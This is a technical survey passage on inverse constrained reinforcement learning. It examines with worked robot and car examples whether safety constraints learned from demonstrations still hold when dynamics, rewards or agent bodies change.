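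Their Theorem 5.3 gives the general condition for the agent to become unsafe under a hard constraint. In the source, the expert's action has a higher corrected value than the unsafe action. The agent becomes unsafe if the transfer raises the value of the unsafe action, relative to every alternative, by more than its deficit in the source. The change in value has three parts, due to changes in the reward, the transition law and the policy the agent follows afterwards.

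New dynamics can have this effect even if the reward stays the same. Suppose a soft-optimal delivery robot chooses between the road and a shortcut through a park for each trip. It receives a reward of 10 if it arrives on time, which always happens through the park and happens nine times in ten by road. The reward comes one step after the choice, and then the robot returns to the depot whatever it does. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the park is better by 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot would use it for 71% of trips. A rule limits park use to 20% of trips, and the expert uses the full 20%.

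The observer can explain this with a penalty for using the park. The penalty needed to bring the share down from 71% to 20% is 0.9 + log 4, or about 2.29. Roadworks then reduce the road's chance of an on-time arrival to one half, which raises the park's advantage to 4.5. The table shows what the new robot does in this case and what it would do if the road became perfectly reliable.

| Chance that the road is on time | Trips through the park, with the old penalty | Trips through the park, with the explicit limit | Penalty that would match the limit |
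|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (source) | 20% | 20% | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 5.89 |
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 1.39 |

The limit binds in all three environments, but the penalty needed to enforce it changes. With the old penalty, the robot uses the park too much when the road gets worse and too little when the road gets better.

More experts don't necessarily help the observer find a penalty that works. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that a single penalty sometimes can't explain two experts who face the same constraint but have different rewards. Under the original dynamics, if a second delivery robot received 50 for each on-time arrival, the park would be worth 4.5 more to it, so explaining its behavior would take a penalty of 5.89 instead of 2.29.

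### What remains unknown about the cost

Inferring the cost separately from the reward avoids the problem of a changing multiplier, but one expert rarely determines the cost completely. Suppose a soft-optimal expert has one binding constraint, with cost c and multiplier ξ. Its policy is soft-optimal for r − ξc and the observer knows r, so the representation theorem determines ξc up to a shaping term. The observer can't separate ξ from the scale of c, but this is harmless if the budget is in the same units as c.

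The shaping term matters more. In the source it adds the same amount to every policy's total cost, and the budget can absorb that amount. In the target, an agent with the learned cost in effect has to keep the expected total of

c(s,a) + γ(E'[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,a])

within the true budget, where v is unknown. The remainder is zero only for actions that lead to the same states as before, or to states with the same average v.

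For example, the observer of the delivery robot could add to the cost a charge of 1 for each on-time arrival, a credit of 0.81 for each use of the road, and a credit of 0.9 for each use of the park. Under the old dynamics these extra terms cancel on average, so the modified cost explains the expert's behavior equally well. When the road is on time only half the time, each road trip receives 0.36 too much credit, so the robot can use the park for 41% of trips without exceeding the budget. Knowing that the cost depends only on the choice of route would rule out the extra terms, just as restricting the form of a reward reduces its ambiguity.

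For unrestricted costs, even U_P = U_P' doesn't guarantee that an inferred constraint transfers. A term can be a shaping term under both transition laws but come from a different function v under each, so it adds different amounts to total cost in the source and the target. Such a shift in a reward has no effect on behavior, but in a cost it uses up or frees part of the budget, much as it changed the predicted level of welfare.

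If the expert maximizes reward alone, there is more ambiguity. The fitting costs that Yue and colleagues use have the form

c(s,a) = ζ(s,a)A(s,a) + v(s) − γ E[v(s') | s,a]

where A is the advantage and ζ is a nonnegative function that is positive wherever A is positive. An action that would have earned more than the expert's must therefore lead to extra cost, but the observer doesn't know how much.

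Under a hard constraint the amount doesn't matter, since any positive cost forbids an action. Lemma 5.2 states that a learned cost then blocks every action that would be tempting in both environments, meaning that it would earn more than the expert's action in each. The proof assumes that the learned cost is positive at the action itself, whereas the formula guarantees only that the action leads to a cost sooner or later. If stepping onto an icy slope always ends in a ravine, the cost may belong to the step or to the ravine, and the source data fit both. An agent that has learned to avoid only the step may enter the ravine by a new route. (For this reason, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) interprets learned constraints as reachability sets.)

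The lemma also doesn't cover dangerous actions that the expert had no reason to take in the source. The formula assigns no extra cost to an action that earns less reward than the expert's, but this is only a convention, because the expert would avoid such an action whether or not it was forbidden. If a robot never had a reason to cross a wet floor, its behavior can't show that wet floors are forbidden. If new dynamics make the floor a shortcut, a robot using the inferred constraints could cross it and have an accident. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would be safer, but it could prevent the new agent from doing its task. Demonstrations of other tasks are more useful, since each task gives the expert a reason to take different actions unless they are forbidden.

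With a positive budget, the size of the cost matters again. In another example from Yue and colleagues, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring a discount that applies to both. They assume the expert does not randomize, so it avoids the cell. A learned cost of 0.85 also explains this behavior. Under the target dynamics, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The expected true cost is 0.9, still over budget, but the expected learned cost is 0.765, so the agent enters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out a similar problem with costs learned from comparisons. The same ranking can be consistent with different expected total costs, so it may not determine whether a policy meets its budget.

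### When a transferred cost gives a nearly optimal policy

A safe policy can still perform poorly. Theorem 5.7 of Yue and colleagues adapts the regret bound for a reward learned from one expert. It assumes that agents are soft-optimal, that the true cost is the same in both environments, and that every policy spends at least a minimum share of its time in each permitted state.

Let r' and ξ' be the target's reward and price. The theorem takes the policy that is optimal for the true cost and measures how far it falls short of the best value of r' − ξ'ĉ, where ĉ is the learned cost. If this shortfall is at most ε₁ under the old dynamics, then under the new dynamics it is at most

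ε = (2/η) max{(ξ' d sin θ_max)², 2ε₁/σ}

Here d is the distance between the learned and true costs, θ_max is the largest principal angle between the shaping subspaces, and η and σ are the constants from the bound for rewards. The same limit applies when a policy follows the learned cost and its loss is measured under the true cost, because the proof uses only the distance between the two combined rewards.

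(The printed bound leaves out ξ', halves the first term and measures d after removing the target's shaping terms. The proof supports only the version given here.)

The condition is hard to check because it requires the learned cost to explain the expert's behavior under the old dynamics at the new price, and demonstrations show behavior only at the old price. In the delivery example, the price rises from 2.29 to 5.89, which magnifies any error in the learned cost. The bound also depends on the same very small σ that made the corresponding bound for rewards uninformative in small examples.

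A small ε doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its budget, either. The theorem treats exceeding the budget as a loss weighted by ξ', and extra reward can offset most of that loss. If the delivery robot used the park for 25% of trips instead of 20%, its shortfall would be only about 0.007 per trip. Yue and colleagues present the result for hard constraints, but no finite ξ' can hold a soft-optimal agent to a budget of zero, because the entropy bonus gives every action a positive probability.

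### Experiments with transferred constraints

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four grids of 49 cells. Between source and target, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The reward at the goal was 1 in every source and rose to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four targets. Corrections converged faster than learned costs in the sources, but in the targets they led agents into forbidden cells. With the learned costs, agents in the targets eventually committed no violations and matched the expert's reward.

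Since the reward and the dynamics changed together, these tests don't show how much of the failure came from the dynamics. Another test in the first grid changed only the reward at the goal, with a soft budget of 0.015. The correction was safe at rewards of 1.2 and 1.4 but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2, while the learned cost was safe at every level. In a test with a simulated two-legged robot, the target had rewards 10% higher and noise in the robot's observations, but the same underlying physics. The correction again failed to prevent violations.

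Anwar and colleagues had earlier transferred a constraint to agents with different bodies. Their method learned from a simulated four-legged robot that one region was off limits. They then applied the constraint to the same robot with two legs disabled. They also applied it to a point-shaped robot with no legs and a different task, after relearning the constraint from the original robot's position alone. Both new agents reached expert-level performance. A competing method, which added a learned penalty to the known reward, had worked equally well on the original robot. After the transfer, agents trained with that penalty committed no violations but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint at all, apparently because the penalty ruled out too many harmless actions.

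## Does a learned constraint describe the task or the old dynamics?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists generalization across environments as an advantage of learned constraints, and the constraint that Anwar and colleagues transferred from one robot body to others seems to support this. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that such a constraint usually reflects the old dynamics in part. An expert who avoids failure also avoids every state from which failure has become unavoidable, and an observer can't tell those states from the failures themselves.

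### States where it is already too late

The failure set contains the states in which the agent has already failed, for example by hitting a wall. The backward reachable tube contains these states and every state from which the agent cannot avoid failing when disturbances, such as wind, are at their worst. The failure set depends only on the task, but the tube also depends on the dynamics.

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall at speed v and can slow down at a rate of at most b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the tube contains every combination of speed and distance at which the wall is closer than that. At 20 m/s, a car with weak brakes (b = 4 m/s²) needs 50 m to stop, and one with strong brakes (b = 8 m/s²) needs 25 m. Someone watching careful drivers with weak brakes never sees a car doing 20 m/s within 50 m of the wall. Either a rule against hitting the wall or a rule against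 being that close at that speed would explain this.

Lemma 4.1 of the paper states in general that the best policies that avoid the failure set are exactly the best policies that avoid the tube. A policy that entered the tube would end in failure, so a policy that never fails never enters it. Conversely, the tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure.

The lemma shows only that the behavior fits both sets. Theorem 4.2 shows that a standard algorithm returns the tube. The algorithm first trains a soft-optimal learner with no constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The ideal classifier gives each state the score

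ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ measures how often each agent visits s. The unconstrained learner has some chance of visiting every state. The expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube, but none of visiting a state inside it. The score is therefore infinite exactly on the tube, after a single round.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state, because the classifier also marks safe states as unsafe if the expert never visits them. This assumption is more realistic when the demonstrations cover many tasks. The proof also assumes that the expert guards against the worst disturbances, since an expert that faces only mild ones can pass through the tube unharmed. Finally, the task must last long enough for any impending crash to happen.

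An algorithm that favors small constraints could return a constraint smaller than the tube, since the failure set explains the behavior equally well. Anwar and colleagues include a term that discourages marking too much as forbidden, which may have this effect.

### Two simulated cars

The paper tests the theorem on a simulated car that has to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading, and the car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the controls change this. In the agile version, the controls can change the speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn the car at up to 1.5 radians per unit of time. In the less agile version, both limits are 0.7. Disturbances push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

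When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance (0.85) can push it forward. The other car can reverse at only 0.1.

For each car, the researchers computed the true tube on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states, then inferred a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each inferred constraint resembled the tube of the car that supplied its demonstrations. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly.

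For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. The paper suggests that the problem had gone unnoticed because earlier work mostly used agile systems, for which a constraint that describes the tube looks like one that describes the task.

### Moving the constraint to another car

The paper assesses transfer by comparing tubes, but does not test a constraint learned with one car on the other. The example of the car in front of the wall shows what to expect. The result depends on whether the new car plans its whole route with its own dynamics or only checks whether its current state is allowed and brakes when it reaches the limit.

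| Constraint learned with | New car | Planning the whole route | Checking the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | Strong brakes | Safe but too cautious | Safe but too cautious |
| Strong brakes | Weak brakes | Safe, with no loss | Brakes from 25 m and hits the wall at 14 m/s |

With strong brakes, a car 40 m from the wall can safely travel at 25.3 m/s, but the constraint learned with weak brakes allows only 17.9 m/s. That constraint can also make a task impossible. If the car comes around a bend at 20 m/s and the wall is 40 m ahead, it already violates the constraint, although it could stop with 15 m to spare.

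In the other direction, a constraint learned with strong brakes allows 20 m/s until the wall is 25 m away. A car with weak brakes will crash if it waits until then to brake. It will stop in time if its planner looks far enough ahead to predict that braking any later than 50 m from the wall leads into the forbidden region.

By the same reasoning, for a planning agent, a learned constraint that forbids at least the whole failure set transfers without loss, for every task, if and only if the forbidden set lies inside the new system's tube. Any policy that avoids failure also avoids the tube, so it obeys a constraint that forbids only states inside the tube. If the forbidden set extends outside the tube, the constraint forbids some state from which the new agent could have stayed safe.

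This condition contradicts the paper's claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system will make a less agile one too cautious. The paper assumes that the less agile system has the larger tube, so the learned constraint lies inside that tube and causes no loss. The condition is consistent with the paper's other conclusions, that moving a constraint from the most agile system to a less agile one is harmless and that moving one to a more agile system causes excessive caution.

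Learned rewards can have a similar problem when the new agent is more capable than the demonstrator. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who control a robot through an interface that prevents smooth movement along several axes at once. Their demonstrations are slow and broken into segments, so rewards inferred from them reflect the interface's limits.

Learning the tube is an advantage if the dynamics stay the same. For example, a safety filter, which overrides a controller only when the controller is about to do something dangerous, needs the boundary beyond which it is too late to act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses inferred constraints to train such filters for four simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. The filters performed about as well as filters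 trained with the correct safety labels. Each filter was for the system that supplied its demonstrations, so the study didn't test transfer to new dynamics.

### Why some constraints transferred anyway

In Anwar and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the forbidden region for all three robots was everything more than 3 units behind the origin. A walking robot can probably stop within a short distance, so its tube would be only slightly larger than the region.

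The constraint for the robot with no legs also depended on position alone, so it couldn't include a speed-dependent limit. In the wall example, some careful drivers creep up to the wall, so the only position no driver occupies is the wall itself. An observer who records only positions would therefore learn the failure set, which a car could use for planning whatever brakes it has.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another early test, also transferred learned costs to other types of agents with different rewards. The paper notes that the benchmarks of the time used fairly simple constraints, often on location. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about constraints on speed or force.

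Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tested harder constraints. Their method attributes as much of the expert's behavior as it can to a task reward built from a few hand-picked features, and treats the rest as the constraint. In one task, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15°. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers then tested it in 6,000 simulated settings with three types of object, two of them new. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, as much as 72% more than the next best method. A real robot arm that had learned with a bar also carried a T-shaped object.

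Changing the object changes the dynamics, because objects of different shapes tip over differently. But the tray, the forces the robot could apply and the recorded features stayed the same. In the other two tasks, following a wall and wiping a surface while pressing hard enough, only the shape of the wall or surface changed. The method from Anwar and colleagues was second best in the tray test. It had transferred well to new bodies, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues conclude that its constraints still contained parts of the old task, though a tube that depended on the old object could also have contributed to the drop.

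*ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order and timing of events and tests them in new environments. In one task, a robot puts a peg into a shallow hole, and the new environments tilt the hole by 45° or 90° in either direction. This again changes the geometry of the task rather than how well the robot can steer or stop. A direct test of the tube argument would take a system that is slow to stop and change only its brakes.

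### Learning from several systems

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests two remedies but doesn't prove that either works. One is to learn a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. For rewards, Villin and colleagues prove that learning under several dynamics helps.

If each learned constraint is exactly a tube, their intersection contains every failure state because each tube does. The condition for planning agents implies that this intersection transfers without loss if and only if it lies inside the new system's tube. A similar condition applies to rewards learned from two experts, where the shaping terms shared by the two sources must lie in the target's shaping subspace.

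But adding systems doesn't always shrink the intersection. Cars with weaker brakes have tubes that contain those of cars with stronger brakes, so the intersection is just the tube of the car with the strongest brakes. After learning from cars with b = 4 and b = 8, the observer still forbids 20 m/s within 25 m of the wall, even though a new car with b = 16 could stop in 12.5 m. Adding systems is more useful when they have different strengths. If one car brakes well and another steers well, each can escape from some states where the other would hit an obstacle, and the intersection leaves out all of those states.

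Estimation errors are a further risk, because the intersection permits a dangerous state if any one of the learned constraints wrongly permits it. If each of five constraints independently misses 2% of the failure states, their intersection misses almost 10%. Wrongly forbidding a safe state becomes rarer, because all five constraints would have to forbid it.

### Features that do not depend on the dynamics

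The other suggestion is to define the constraint using features whose meaning stays the same when the dynamics change. A proof in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* supports a version of this idea. The proof assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, and that every demonstrator stays within every budget. If a new policy's expected feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, each of its costs is the same weighted average of their costs, so the policy also stays within every budget.

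Suppose one driver spends 10 seconds per trip in a bus lane and never brakes hard, while another avoids the lane but brakes hard four times. A policy that averages 5 seconds in the lane and two hard stops per trip obeys any linear limit that both drivers obey. The theorem assumes unchanged dynamics, but its proof doesn't use the transition law. The guarantee therefore also holds on an icy road, as long as the features, weights and budgets stay the same.

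The choice of features still matters. If the feature is contact with the wall, the demonstrators' total is zero, and a new policy that matches it never hits the wall, whatever the car's brakes. If the feature is driving faster than 20 m/s within 25 m of the wall, a policy can match the demonstrators' total of zero and still crash a car with weak brakes.

The method's policies stayed safe in two tests with changed dynamics, whereas policies copied from the demonstrators became unsafe. In grids of 100 cells, the chance of a random move fell from 20% to zero. In a driving simulator, the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. However, under new dynamics there may be no policy whose feature totals are an average of the demonstrators'. When the optimizer found no such policy in the driving tests, the car stood still before the intersection and received no reward.

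### Modeling the dynamics separately

An observer who knows the dynamics can better distinguish failure states from states where failure has only become unavoidable. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for trajectories that the dynamics allow and that meet the expert's objective better than the demonstrations do. Since the expert didn't choose these trajectories, each must contain a forbidden state. The method marks a state as certainly unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data forbids it. The true constraint is one of those that fit, so under some conditions on the shape of the failure set and the grid used to represent it, every marked state is in the failure set, and states where failure is merely unavoidable are left unmarked.

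The marked set can be very small, though. A trajectory that goes deep into the failure set must first cross its outer layer, so forbidding that layer alone would explain why the expert rejected the trajectory. Chou and colleagues prove that the observer can be certain only about a layer no thicker than the distance the system can move in one time step, which shrinks to just the boundary in continuous time. An agent that moves further in each step could jump over the layer. Chou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of dynamics, but learned the constraint afresh for each.

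Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also keep the dynamics and the constraint separate, but learn both from safe demonstrations. They use the learned dynamics to generate behavior that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treat it as evidence of what the constraint forbids. For constraints of a known form, they also analyze how errors in the learned dynamics affect the result.

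Such errors can make the learned constraint depend on the old dynamics again. Suppose the observer believes that the weak brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² when their true limit is 4 m/s². A driver who is traveling at 20 m/s and starts braking 50 m from the wall then seems to have started 10 m too early. The observer may infer a speed limit near the wall to explain this, although the driver was only trying not to hit the wall.
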